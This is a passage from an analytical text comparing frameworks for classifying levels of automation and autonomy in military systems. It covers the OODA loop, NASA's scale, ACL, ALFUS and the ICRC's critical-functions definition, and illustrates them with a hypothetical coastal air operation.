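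A designer could apply them to the proposal to raise the recognition aid's analysis from level 4 to level 9. Workload would fall because the crew would look at far fewer images, but situation awareness would also fall because they would lose sight of the other traffic on the road. Users also have little reason to check an aid that is nearly always right, and after a year of rarely checking it they might no longer be able to recognise a launcher when the software fails. The designer might decide that the lighter workload does not justify these losses and leave analysis at level 4, with the label and the raw image side by side. Researchers dispute whether people in real operations behave as the model predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex systems.

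Secondary tests include reliability, the consequences of error, and how easily the automation fits with other equipment. Suppose 1,000 trucks use the coast road in a day and six of them are launchers. The software flags all six, and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. It is 99% accurate, but it flags about ten ordinary trucks along with the six launchers, so more than half of its warnings are false.

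The harm from a false warning depends on the action that follows it. If each warning sends a second drone to take a closer look, a false one wastes a few minutes of flying time, and the computer could reasonably send the drone without human approval. If each warning launches a missile, the software would destroy ten ordinary trucks a day. The designer can therefore set the same software to level 7 for redirecting a drone and keep the decision to fire at level 1.

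The choice is harder for the ship's gun, because holding fire can also be a fatal error. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, groups defensive weapons with airbags and pacemakers, which must act before a person can intervene. In his view, the consequences of failure are so serious that such systems need extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. He also blames excessive autonomy for disasters with the Patriot, an American air defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. A captain who expects friendly aircraft nearby could switch the gun to command mode, which would allow a check on each shot but slow the response to a real missile.

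### A profile for a planning tool

The same method works for software that doesn't control weapons, such as a hypothetical planning tool for the joint force commander who has to protect the transport flights. The tool gathers intelligence reports and data on each squadron's readiness from military databases, and displays them (information acquisition at level 7). It models the air defence network, estimates how each possible operation would turn out, and shows its estimates (information analysis at level 7). It offers the commander three courses of action (decision selection at level 3). Once the commander has chosen one, it drafts the orders and sends them when an officer approves (action implementation at level 5).

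The headquarters' profile, 7-7-3-5, shows that the commander makes the choice, but from a short list and mostly using estimates that nobody on the staff produced. The loop terms would describe this arrangement only as "a human in the loop".

The profile does not show how much force the commander has committed. Suppose a duty officer in the drone unit uses similar software to plan one reconnaissance flight. It collects weather reports and earlier sightings, estimates where the launchers may be, offers three routes, and sends the flight plan once the officer approves it. Its profile is also 7-7-3-5, although the officer commits one unarmed drone for an afternoon and the commander commits two fighter squadrons, a jamming squadron and a drone unit for ten days. Level 3 is correct for both choices because it describes how the person and the computer share a decision, not how many aircraft move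 as a result. This limit exists because Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for a single decisive step.

The commander's one choice may also settle several of the twelve decisions in an operation, including the course of action, the units and some of the priorities among targets. An analyst could give each of these decisions its own profile, which would be more accurate but would still leave out the size of the force. Parasuraman and colleagues do tell designers to weigh how serious a decision's consequences could be, so a careful designer would treat the two tools differently. The designer might require the commander's tool to list every option, which would lower its decision stage to level 2. But the level would not show that the size of the force was the reason.

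Level 3 also does not specify which options the computer removed. The commander's original staff had offered a longer route for the transports, outside missile range. If the tool dropped that route because it would burn too much fuel, the commander would choose among three ways of attacking and might never consider not attacking. Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should work out what the person and the computer depend on each other for, such as the factors that affected the list of options, the reasons for a recommendation and the computer's confidence in it. Two planning tools at level 3 could differ on all of these points.

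### Automation as a choice for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues argue that designers need an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Automation changes the work people do and can create new demands for coordination. Whether a weapon should be autonomous is therefore too broad a question for an engineer, who can instead decide how far to automate the search, the identification, the choice of target and the firing, and check how each decision affects the crew. For example, an army that wants people to make every decision to fire can still automate the search completely, and a lawyer who objects to software choosing targets can still accept software that points a camera.

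Shneiderman considers the four stages an improvement on the original list, but he thinks they still present full automation as the goal. That seems unfair to the 2000 model, whose tests can lead a designer to lower a level as well as raise it. His more serious criticism is that the ten levels form one line from human control to computer control, so more of one means less of the other. He would measure the two separately, and cites surgical robots that are highly automated and also give surgeons finer control. Suppose engineers add a display to the ship's gun that shows the sailor why the computer has classed an object as a threat, and move the stop button within reach. The sailor would have more control, but the gun's profile in automatic mode would still be 7-7-6-7.

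Later researchers disagree about how much the model helps designers, and the Defense Science Board rejected levels as a basis for planning development. In a 2017 exchange, David Kaber, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), questioned whether levels were useful in design. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Sheridan conceded more than Wickens, according to EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. He thought it might be impossible to make a science of dividing functions between people and machines, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

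Sheridan's doubt concerns the choice of levels, and engineers can still use them to describe an existing system. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the 1978 report was never intended to guide design. *Designing by Degree*, by van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO (2026), still proposes levels of automation as part of a shared language for people who design human–machine teams.

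## Classifying by the steps of the OODA loop

Officers describe a decision in the four steps of the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a fighter pilot who retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975, developed it over some twenty years of briefings. The steps roughly match the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Engineers and lawyers have used the loop in much the same way, asking how much of each step the machine does and how much it leaves to a person.

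### Boyd's loop and the four-box version

Boyd began with air combat. According to Grant Hammond's introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd had a standing $40 bet that he could outmanoeuvre any pilot for a kill in less than 40 seconds, and he never lost it. He advised getting inside the adversary's "observation-orientation-decision-action time cycle or loop", on a chart that his associate Chet Richards reproduces on his website, Slightly East of New (2010). An opponent who is still reacting to the last manoeuvre has an outdated picture of the fight and becomes confused.

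Boyd later applied the idea to whole armies and headquarters. His *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987) lists American command failures, including Desert One, the abandoned 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, and the evacuation of Saigon. He noted that institutions had responded with more and better sensors, computers and fusion centres, but he was looking for a different remedy.

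Boyd did not draw the full loop until 1995. Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies* recalls that he posted a pencil draft early that year, and that the main argument over the finished graphic concerned the arrows inside the "orient" box. The diagram, which Air University's *Boyd's OODA Loop* prints in a corrected form, differs from the familiar circle of four boxes in several ways:

- Orientation is the largest part. It contains five things that act on one another: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of analysis and synthesis.
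- Feedback runs from decisions and actions to observation. Boyd labelled a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test", so a decision may lead to another look at the enemy instead of an attack.
- "Implicit guidance and control" runs straight from orientation to observation and to action, without passing through a decision.

An analyst who has hunted missile launchers for a year may point a camera at the shade under a bridge without making a conscious choice, because in the analyst's experience launchers hide there. A pilot may turn away from an incoming missile before weighing any alternatives. In Boyd's diagram both actions follow from orientation, but the four-box version does not account for either.

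The simplified version also encourages the belief that the faster side wins, which INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) warns is an over-simplification. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a fight in which one side cycles faster but in the wrong direction, and so helps its opponent. In the coastal operation, the enemy's air defence commander might decide in two minutes what takes the joint force commander's staff an hour. But if decoys have convinced the air defence commander that the transports will come from the north, the launchers will reach the wrong place sooner.

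### NASA's eight levels for each step

Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, turned the loop into a scale for measuring autonomy in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003). They were designing flight-management software for a planned crewed spacecraft and needed to know how autonomous to make it. They had studied the four-stage model but preferred Boyd's terms because his loop included feedback and implicit control. Their spacecraft already had an equivalent of implicit control in its guidance system, which kept flying as programmed unless a person or the new software intervened.

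Proud and colleagues gave each step its own eight-level scale. In condensed form:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person gathers and monitors all data | Person does all analysis | Person ranks the options unaided | Only a person can execute |
| 2 | Person gathers; computer is the backup | Person analyses; computer is the backup | Person ranks, with the computer as a tool | Person executes; computer is the backup |
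| 3 | Computer shows all data, unfiltered | Computer analyses, with a person as backup; person interprets | Both rank; person's ranking prevails | Computer executes after approval |
| 4 | Computer shows all data and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses; person interprets | Both rank; computer's ranking prevails | Computer allows a preset time for a veto |
| 5 | Computer shows only filtered data | Computer interprets, with a person as backup | Computer ranks and shows all results, with reasons | Veto time depends on the situation |
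| 6 | Computer filters and ranks what it shows | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shorter list, with reasons | Computer executes, reports, and allows an override afterwards |
| 7 | Computer shows only that it is working | Computer shows results only in programmed circumstances | Computer shows a shorter list, without reasons | As level 6, but reports only if circumstances require |
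| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer allows no intervention |

The person leads at levels 1 and 2, the computer works with a person at levels 3 to 5, and the computer works independently from level 6. Proud and colleagues caution that level 5 in one column does not have the same costs or training needs as level 5 in another.

The ship's defensive gun, used against an incoming missile, is a military example of the scale. The console displays every object on the radar and highlights the threats (Observe 4). The computer identifies each object and shows the result (Orient 6). Suppose it also ranks the threats and lists the most urgent few without explanation (Decide 7). In automatic mode the sailor has a limited time to stop the gun, depending on the missile's speed and distance (Act 5). In command mode the gun waits for approval (Act 3).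 The gun's profile is therefore 4-6-7-5 in automatic mode and 4-6-7-3 in command mode.

When the four-stage model was scored with Sheridan's levels, the two modes differed at the decision stage. On the OODA scale they differ only under Act, because Proud and colleagues noticed that Sheridan's list mixed choosing an action with executing it, and separated the two. A ministry that wanted a person to approve every shot would have to limit autonomy under Act, since a limit under Decide would not distinguish the two modes.

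To choose a level of autonomy for a function, the NASA team used a 35-question questionnaire covering factors such as how much time is available and how easily a person could understand the output. The answers gave two limits, the most autonomy people would trust and the most worth paying for, and the lower limit applied. In the sample results, monitoring the need for a launch-pad abort had a trust limit of 4.00 and a cost-benefit limit of 7.38, so the designers could stop at 4 or try to earn more trust through tests and training. Carrying out the abort had a trust limit of 6.76 and a slightly lower cost-benefit limit of 6.63, so cost was the constraint.

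These numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the team had not yet calibrated the questionnaire. A result of 5 did not reliably mean level 5 on the scale. Proud and colleagues also report that "decide" functions tended to be the least autonomous in each phase of flight, but their sample results do not clearly support this. In the ascent phase, all three "observe" functions scored 4.00, while the six "decide" functions scored between 4.09 and 6.56. NASA kept developing the approach, and *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes a later tool for its Crew Exploration Vehicle.

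### A lawyer's use of the loop

Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "The Loop"*, applied the same idea to the regulation of drones. They found the debate over whether humans are "in" or "out of" the loop too crude to base rules on, and proposed measuring a machine's autonomy by how much it depends on people as it observes, orients, decides and acts. Three things determine that dependence: how often an operator must step in, how well the machine copes with unfamiliar surroundings, and how far it may change its plan without asking.

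Their example is a robot that meets a boulder on a road. One version stops and calls its operator. Another goes around the boulder by itself. A third, more assertive version normally requires a 90% chance of success, but lowers its threshold when its only way forward is a jump with an 80% chance. The three robots might see equally well and still differ greatly at the decide step.

Marra and McNeil say that the "loop" in the debate over drones is Boyd's OODA loop. This is historically doubtful, since the term came to weapons from control engineering, but official usage had certainly combined the two senses. They quote a 2009 Air Force plan that expected unmanned aircraft to compress the OODA loop and humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The engineering sense also survives. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI, and a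 quotation in its notes traces automation from "open-loop mechanization" to closed-loop control, terms unrelated to Boyd.

Marra and McNeil's more useful point is that a machine goes through many loops in a mission, perhaps dozens or thousands, some to steer and some to shoot, so regulators should ask which loop they mean, which of its steps matter, and how much discretion the machine has in those steps. A law could let a drone complete every step alone when it is only moving through empty space. For shooting, the law could forbid anything above level 5 on Sheridan's scale, so that a person must approve each shot even if the drone could fire without approval. The equivalent limit on NASA's scale would be level 3 for the Act step.

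A law could also regulate the earlier steps. For example, it could require the drone to watch for longer or use more sensors before going on if a first scan suggested that children might be present. This would address a weakness of approval rules, which an officer can satisfy by approving a strike on thin evidence, without protecting anyone. But Marra and McNeil also describe a regime, concerned mainly with accountability, in which a machine could decide to kill as long as a human was answerable for its errors. Analysing the loop shows where a rule could apply, but not how strict it should be.

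### One vocabulary for pilots and headquarters

The best reason to classify by the OODA loop is that the military already knows it. Marra and McNeil note that the Marine Corps' basic manual on warfighting discusses the loop and endorses Boyd's claim that the side that consistently completes it faster gains a growing advantage. Marine Corps University Press published a new edition of Boyd's briefings in 2025, with a chapter on the loop. An engineer will probably get a better answer from a squadron commander by asking which parts of "orient" the software should do than by asking about information analysis.

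The loop also applies at every scale. Hammond quotes the British strategist Colin Gray, who praised its "extensive domain of applicability". A pilot who sees a missile, recognises the type, picks a manoeuvre and turns has completed a loop in seconds. A joint force commander's staff takes days to collect reports on the air defence network, work out how it functions, choose a course of action and issue orders. The same four columns could describe both a missile-warning computer and a planning tool, whereas the three-position scheme of in, on and out of the loop is harder to apply to the planning tool.

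The loop also has the advantage of including feedback. When the first missile misses the launcher, the miss counts as a new observation, which may change the staff's idea of what the launcher is doing. In a plain sequence of stages, the analyst has to start again from the beginning.

### Whose loop it is

The loop's generality has a price. Since it fits a pilot and a headquarters equally well, the statement "the machine decides" does not indicate which of them the machine has replaced. Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, call the OODA loop "really many loops working together". They also describe work at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering organisation, that arranges a mission's planning problems in a hierarchy. Problems at the top have long time horizons and little detail, and those at the bottom have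 short horizons and a lot of detail. Command of the coastal operation is arranged in much the same way:

| Owner of the loop | Time for one cycle | What "decide" means | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile's guidance computer | Fractions of a second | Steer left or right | Neither kind |
| Officer who approves strikes | Minutes | Attack this launcher now, with this missile | Engagement authority |
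| Leader of a flight of four aircraft | Minutes | Send two aircraft to distract the radar and two to attack | Authority over forces, within the flight |
| Air component commander | A day | Send one squadron against the northern radars | Authority over forces |
| Joint force commander | Days | Blind the network instead of hunting launchers | Authority over forces |

The times are rough. Software could score 7 or 8 at the decide step in any row. In the first row, Decide 8 would describe an ordinary homing missile, whose computer shows nobody the options it weighs. Such a missile would cause little public concern. In the last row, even Decide 7 would mean that software had ranked the ways to fight the campaign and shown the commander a short list without reasons.

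The loops are also connected. When the joint force commander acts by issuing an order, the order becomes an input to the Observe and Orient steps of the air component commander's loop. It also removes options from every loop below. A force could therefore keep a human in the strike officer's loop, at Act 3, while software at Act 6 in the air component's loop sent the squadrons out and reported afterwards. It would be true of that force both that a human approves every strike and that a machine commands the squadrons.

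Claims about speed have the same gap, because "compress the OODA loop" can refer to the loop of an officer approving one strike or that of a commander directing the whole force. If software cuts the approval of a strike from ten minutes to one, it shortens the strike officer's loop, but the joint force commander may still need three days to realize that blinding the network is not working and that the transports should take the longer route.

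Asking "which loop", as Marra and McNeil do, partly solves the problem, but their examples all concern what one machine does, such as moving round an obstacle or firing a missile. For a headquarters, the label also has to name the person or unit whose loop it is and the action that ends the loop. Proud and colleagues avoided the problem by listing 137 functions of their spacecraft's software and scoring them one at a time. A military list could start with the twelve decisions in the coastal operation.

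### Whether command works in a loop

Some critics, among them the British military writer Jim Storr, doubt that command is a loop. A headquarters keeps watching the enemy while it acts. In the coastal operation, analysts study the radars while one squadron is attacking and another is planning, and the commander makes decisions as the need arises. Marra and McNeil concede that even proponents call the four-step model a gross oversimplification, partly because the steps overlap.

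Boyd's defenders reply that he never meant a sequence and that the critics are attacking the four-box version. His 1995 diagram supports them, because a note on it describes the whole loop as an ongoing process of "many-sided implicit cross-referencing". But *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, published on Slightly East of New, a site friendly to Boyd, reports that he was using the phrase by the mid-1970s without writing down what the loop was, and that as late as 1989 he still described it as a linear process of observing, then orienting, then deciding, then acting. The defenders' reply therefore fits Boyd's final view better than what he taught earlier.

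The defence creates a new difficulty for classifying machines. If Boyd was right that much action flows from orientation without an explicit decision, it would be a mistake to look for autonomy mainly at the decide step. An officer who has worked for months with software that labels certain trucks as launchers may come to see launchers where the software does and approve strikes almost by reflex, though the decision would still formally be the officer's.

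NASA's Orient column covers some of this, because it records who analyses and interprets the data. It leaves out the experience and habits that the analysis draws on, which Boyd put at the centre of the loop. Two planning tools could both score Orient 6 even if one was trained on records of the enemy's air defences and the other on records of an exercise against friendly crews, who moved their launchers once a day.

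## Scales that grade unmanned vehicles by capability

The NASA engineers who adapted the OODA loop scored each function of one spacecraft separately. People who plan and pay for unmanned aircraft wanted a single number for the whole vehicle that they could chart and compare across decades. The best-known result is the Autonomous Control Levels (ACL), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed around 2000.

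Bruce Clough, who led the laboratory's work on control automation, presented the scale in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his team reasoned that because it was "designing algorithms, agents if you will, to replace pilot decision functions", it made sense to turn to researchers who already studied how well people perform such functions. The scale used the pilot as its standard and rated an aircraft higher the more of the pilot's work it took over.

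The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* shows why planners wanted such a number. It was meant to stimulate planning for the next 25 years, and it matched the dates when planners expected new technology to the dates when new aircraft would enter service. For example, they forecast that by 2016 computers would be fast enough to find sea mines in the surf from live drone video. The Navy planned to introduce an uncrewed combat aircraft that same year, so it was reasonable to expect that aircraft to find mines.

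Planners expected armed drones to progress from electronic warfare to ground attack and then to air combat. They thought the pace would depend on increasing autonomy, because these missions require many decisions in a short time. The Department of Defense's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) repeated this argument. Autonomy was also expensive. The 2002 edition put flight-critical software at $500 to $600 per line and noted that a fighter's flight control system might need more than a million lines, which would cost at least half a billion dollars. Planners therefore had good reason to ask how much autonomy a mission needed.

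### From one aircraft to a group

Clough's scale has eleven levels, from 0 to 10 (Baker and Phillips, 2025, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*). The lower levels describe one aircraft and the upper levels describe several working together. The Pentagon's roadmaps used a version whose upper levels are, in ascending order, group coordination, group tactical goals, group strategic goals and autonomous swarms.

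In the table below, the rows for single aircraft follow summaries of Clough's scale, mainly the one in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The rows for groups use the names from the roadmap. The examples and the explanations of the group levels are one interpretation.

| Place on the scale | What the aircraft can do | Example from the coastal operation |
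|---|---|---|
| 0 | Obey a person who flies it by radio | A crew steers the drone along the coast road |
| 1 | Carry out a mission planned in advance | The drone flies a programmed search |
| 2 | Switch between stored plans as the situation changes | It takes a stored inland route when fog covers the coast |
| 3 to 4 or 5 | Deal with faults and other surprises by itself | It keeps searching after a sensor fails |
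| Group coordination | Work with other aircraft | Four drones divide the road between them |
| Group tactical goals | Pursue a shared goal in one action | Told to blind the northern radars tonight, the drones settle which will jam and which will strike |
| Group strategic goals | Pursue a shared goal across an operation | Told to keep the network from working for ten days, the drones settle what to attack first |
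| Autonomous swarms | Act together in large numbers without central command | Dozens of small drones spread over the region and converge on any radar that switches on |

The scale moves from single aircraft to groups near the middle, but the exact level varies. Baker and Phillips report that Clough put the line between levels 4 and 5 in one version and between 5 and 6 in another. Later summaries also differ. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), for example, counts only up to level 9 and places cooperation between aircraft at levels 6 to 9. A "level 5" drone might therefore be able to handle a failed sensor on its own or to share a search with three others. A reader who finds the number in a brochure or contract needs to know which version the writer used.

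Each level also adds functions to the level beneath it. Baker and Phillips point out that every aircraft must therefore reach level 4 or 5 by itself before it can join a group. They consider this too restrictive, especially for a group of different machines. A drone that only followed a programmed orbit could still help the other drones in the coastal operation by jamming radars.

Clough's own work on swarms supports the objection. In *UAV Swarming*, Clough (2002) informally defines swarming as "getting a bunch of small cheap dumb things" to do the job of one expensive smart thing. The members react to what they sense nearby, and the group's behaviour emerges from their reactions. Clough's example is a school of fish, in which no fish has a plan. Engineers can reproduce the school's movement with three rules: head towards the centre of the group, line up with the others and don't hit your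 neighbours. A drone built this way might do badly on the single-aircraft levels and still belong to a swarm, which the roadmaps place at the top.

Clough also distinguishes swarming from deliberate behaviour, in which someone plans beforehand and coordinates the members' efforts to get a particular result. A group that works out how to achieve a strategic goal seems to be behaving deliberately. The roadmaps rank such a group one level below the autonomous swarm, though a swarm in Clough's sense may not plan at all. The top two levels therefore treat two different ways of controlling a group as if they were degrees of the same thing.

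### Command of a group as a higher level of skill

The upper levels of the scale come closest to authority over forces. Drones that pursued group tactical goals would divide tasks among themselves, a job the air component's planners do in the coastal operation. Drones that pursued group strategic goals would start to prioritize targets, which is the joint force commander's decision.

The scale makes these look like further skills that an aircraft acquires once it can handle engine trouble, but the right to direct forces doesn't come from skill. A captain may be able to lead a squadron but has no right to do so until a superior appoints them, and the superior can later withdraw the appointment. Similarly, software that can divide targets among twelve drones has no authority over them until a commander lets it make the assignments. That permission would not change the drone group's ACL score.

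The opposite error is also possible, because a system that scores badly may still have authority. A planning program has no place on a scale for aircraft, but a commander could allow it to send whole squadrons north. The level doesn't determine engagement authority either. An old drone at level 1 could carry a missile that attacks any radar it detects in a programmed area, while a highly rated group of aircraft might carry only cameras.

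The Department of Defense's 2002 roadmap describes a separate scale for drone control software, with five levels that measure how much a ground station can do with a drone. At level 1, the station only receives the drone's imagery second-hand, and at level 5 it controls the aircraft from take-off to landing. These levels concern the station and its users, so a simple drone and an advanced one could both be under level 5 control. The scale covers only human control of drones, but a similar one could record how much control a commander had given to a program.

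Swarms raise a further problem for the commander. Clough lists the advantages of emergent behaviour, including that it needs no central command and tolerates the loss of members. But he also notes that nobody can say exactly when a swarm will achieve a result, only how likely it is to do so within some period, and that nobody can say what a particular member will contribute. The joint force commander needs the radars silent when the first transport arrives, so a probability may not be enough. It is also unclear who assigned each drone its task if the assignment emerged from simple rules.

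Clough and the roadmap planners built the scale to guide research, not to settle legal questions. Cooperation between aircraft is usually harder to program than a single flight, so an engineer deciding what to fund could reasonably rank it higher. Problems arise when a minister or a lawyer reads this chart of future technology as a schedule for handing command to machines.

### ALFUS and its three axes

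While the Air Force was using its levels, other agencies had their own scales, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tried to bring them together. In 2003 it began a series of workshops on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. The first drew people from more than 20 government organisations who had worked with aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), a volume of agreed terms, lists Clough as a contributor, along with NASA's Jeremy Hart, one of the engineers behind the eight-level OODA scale. From 2004 the group worked closely with the Army's Future Combat Systems program, which then planned to build the Pentagon's largest family of robots.

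The main account of the method is Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, a companion volume. Their argument begins with a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help but which nobody would call highly autonomous. A scale that only measured how little a machine needs people would rate it highly. They therefore use three axes:

- Mission complexity covers how hard the task is, including time limits, the precision and collaboration it requires, the presence of an enemy, and the rules of engagement.
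- Environmental complexity, which slides from NIST call environmental difficulty, covers terrain, weather, obstacles, radio interference and other features of the surroundings.
- Human independence covers how much of the sensing, analysis, planning, deciding and acting the machine does for itself.

This is also why the working group renamed its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". A level means little unless the mission and surroundings in which the machine achieves it are known. Huang and colleagues keep the term "level of autonomy" only for the human independence axis, and treat the other two axes as its context.

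Scoring starts with detailed metrics, such as the percentage of a mission that the vehicle's own computers plan and carry out. A weighted average of the metrics gives the score on each axis. Suppose evaluators score a drone that searches the coast road alone, and use a scale from 0 to 10. For mission complexity, they give it 6 for planning, 4 for precision and 2 for collaboration, and count planning twice as heavily as the others:

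Mission complexity = (0.5 × 6) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.25 × 2) = 4.5

Suppose they use the same method to score it 5 for environmental complexity and 7.5 for human independence. The average of the three axes would then be 5.7. Huang and colleagues allow such a single index but think it is probably too simple to convey what a machine can do. Very different machines could get the same score, as they could with an average across the four stages of a task.

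The three separate scores are more useful to a buyer than a single ACL number, which can hide a mismatch between a machine and its mission. Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk in a mission grows with the gap between what it requires and what the machine can do. If the hills behind the coast road required an environmental score of 8, the drone unit would know not to send a drone that scored 5, even if its human independence was high enough.

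ALFUS is hard to apply. *Autonomy levels*, a course page on roboticlab.eu, describes it as a model for combining tests rather than a specific test, so two evaluators who choose different metrics or weights may score the same drone differently. Huang and colleagues concede that the steps between levels may be uneven and partly subjective, and that how to measure a machine's independence is an open question. The axes also overlap. The NIST slides list independence from the operator's communication link as a measure of environmental difficulty, though it seems to fit equally well under human independence. The definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so a homing missile gets no score, however autonomous it is.

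In ALFUS, Huang and colleagues list the "authority hierarchy", for access to data and for carrying out plans, among the factors that make a mission complex. On that metric, a drone that had to get clearance from three headquarters before changing its route would be on a more complex mission than one whose commander let it go anywhere, so a machine could score higher because it had less freedom. This makes sense for engineers, who have to program the requests for clearance, but the metric treats permission as a difficulty to overcome rather than something a commander grants or withholds.

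### The Mitchell Institute's two views

The Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an American air power research organisation, published a newer scheme for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters (Penney and Olsen, 2022). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Penney objected that the Pentagon's existing categories sorted drones by size, weight and altitude, not by how independently they could act.

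In Penney, Olsen and Deptula, in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, a set of slides on the framework, the main worry is that pilots and engineers mean different things by autonomy. A pilot may imagine a capable wingman when the engineer has built an autopilot. The scheme therefore has two views of each aircraft. In the warfighter view, pilots describe the behaviour they need in terms of their own mental tasks. In the engineer view, developers break that behaviour down into the functions, technology and data needed to produce it. Both views use the same divisions:

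- Core functions keep the aircraft flying, and split into "aviate" (control of the aircraft) and "navigate".
- Mission functions include running sensors and releasing weapons.
- Teaming functions let the aircraft work with other aircraft, crewed or not.

Each gets its own level: low automation (1), partial automation (2), full automation (3), semi-autonomous (4) or autonomous (5). Penney and colleagues reserve "autonomy" for systems that can direct themselves and adapt, which they think implies some machine learning, so a machine that perfectly follows a script can reach only level 3.

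The engineers' example is a "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries extra missiles for a human flight lead. It needs level 3 to 5 for flying and navigating, since it has to take off, land and hold formation without a remote pilot. Level 2 is enough for teaming if it only has to pass data to the flight lead. For the mission functions they ask for at least level 1 to 3, and the flight lead still chooses the weapon, the moment and the target. The engineers can then advise against paying for more mission autonomy, because its benefit might at first be smaller than its effect on cost and development time.

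The example also shows that a higher level is not always harder to develop. Penney and colleagues suggest that a level 4 navigation system may be quicker to develop and train than a level 3 one. That is plausible, because programmers who write a full script for formation flying must foresee every manoeuvre, while a system that learns can practise in simulation. The levels are therefore not a reliable guide to which system will be ready first.

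### One drone under three schemes

Suppose the drone over the coast road carries a missile. At first it searches alone and changes its route around bad weather, while its crew chooses each target and fires. The drone unit then either adds three more drones and lets the four divide the road among themselves, or keeps the single drone and lets its software choose the target and fire. The scores are rough, and the ALFUS figures continue the invented example above.

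| Scheme | One drone, crew fires | Four drones divide the road, crews fire | One drone, software chooses the target and fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 3 to 5 | Group coordination, at 5 or 6 | Probably no change |
| ALFUS | Mission 4.5, environment 5, human independence 7.5 | Mission rises to 6 if the collaboration score goes from 2 to 8 | Human independence rises, perhaps to 9 |
| Mitchell Institute | Aviate 3, navigate 4, mission 1, teaming 2 | Teaming rises, perhaps to 4 | Mission rises, perhaps to 4 |

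An officer worried about an unlawful strike would care most about the change to software firing weapons, but this probably doesn't affect a vehicle's ACL score, because the levels depend on plans, faults and cooperation, not on weapons. The Mitchell Institute's scheme shows the change best, since the mission score rises while the others stay the same. It also avoids the ACL ladder's assumption about groups by scoring teaming separately, so a drone can score 1 for its mission functions and 4 for teaming.

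Neither scheme shows why a score is low. The crew may choose every target because the software can't recognise a launcher, or because it can but the commander doesn't trust it. Penney and colleagues define authority in their slides, roughly as where the power to decide and act lies, but the framework has no column for it. Engineers will need years to add a missing capability, while a commander could lift a ban on using an existing one in an afternoon.

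### Separate scales for the group

Baker and Phillips, in work sponsored by the Air Force Research Laboratory, rate a group separately from its members. Their six levels for spacecraft, from 0 to 5, apply either to one satellite or to a whole constellation, so a constellation can have a high level while some of its satellites have low ones. A parallel set of levels covers ground stations. Baker and Phillips intend the levels for explaining spacecraft to lawmakers, officials and the public, and they chose a scale from 0 to 5 because people already know one from driverless cars.

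The levels also refer explicitly to authority. At level 2, the software forecasts faults and proposes remedies but may not act on them. At level 3, it may carry out those remedies without approval, and it also proposes courses of action for the whole mission to people on the ground for approval. At level 4, it carries out the courses of action and reports afterwards, and at level 5 it also sets the mission's parameters. If the spacecraft form a constellation, the move from level 3 to level 4 is close to a grant of authority over forces.

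But in this scheme too, software at higher levels has both more ability and more permission to act. A constellation that could plan a whole mission but needed approval before acting would be at level 3, below one that planned less well but didn't need approval. Baker and Phillips also observe that, in a hierarchy of autonomous systems, a higher element might sacrifice a lower one to save the larger system, much as an army may sacrifice a soldier for a campaign. If the software running four drones over the coast road sent one towards the launchers to draw their fire, it would be making a decision that normally belongs to a commander, even though it fired no weapon itself.

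## Defining autonomous weapons by their critical functions

The definition of an autonomous weapon that lawyers and diplomats use most comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and monitors respect for the law of war. The ICRC looks only at a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting a target and applying force to it. It considers a weapon autonomous if it does both without human intervention, however simple or sophisticated it is. Software that sends a drone towards enemy launchers to draw their fire falls outside this definition because it neither selects a target nor fires a weapon.

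### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC developed this definition around two meetings of government officials and outside experts, in 2014 and 2016. At the time, some governments defined autonomous weapons by their sophistication. The British government, for example, reserved the term for machines with something close to human understanding. No existing weapon met that standard, so a discussion based on it could only be about hypothetical machines.

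In 2016 the ICRC took the opposite approach and defined selection broadly, to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. It defined attack as any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy a target. The ICRC deliberately included some weapons already in service, reasoning that governments could study how armed forces keep those weapons within the law and then judge which new ones would cause problems.

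In May 2021 the ICRC published a formal position that describes how autonomous weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, it starts a strike itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the emissions of a type of radar. The person who activated it doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

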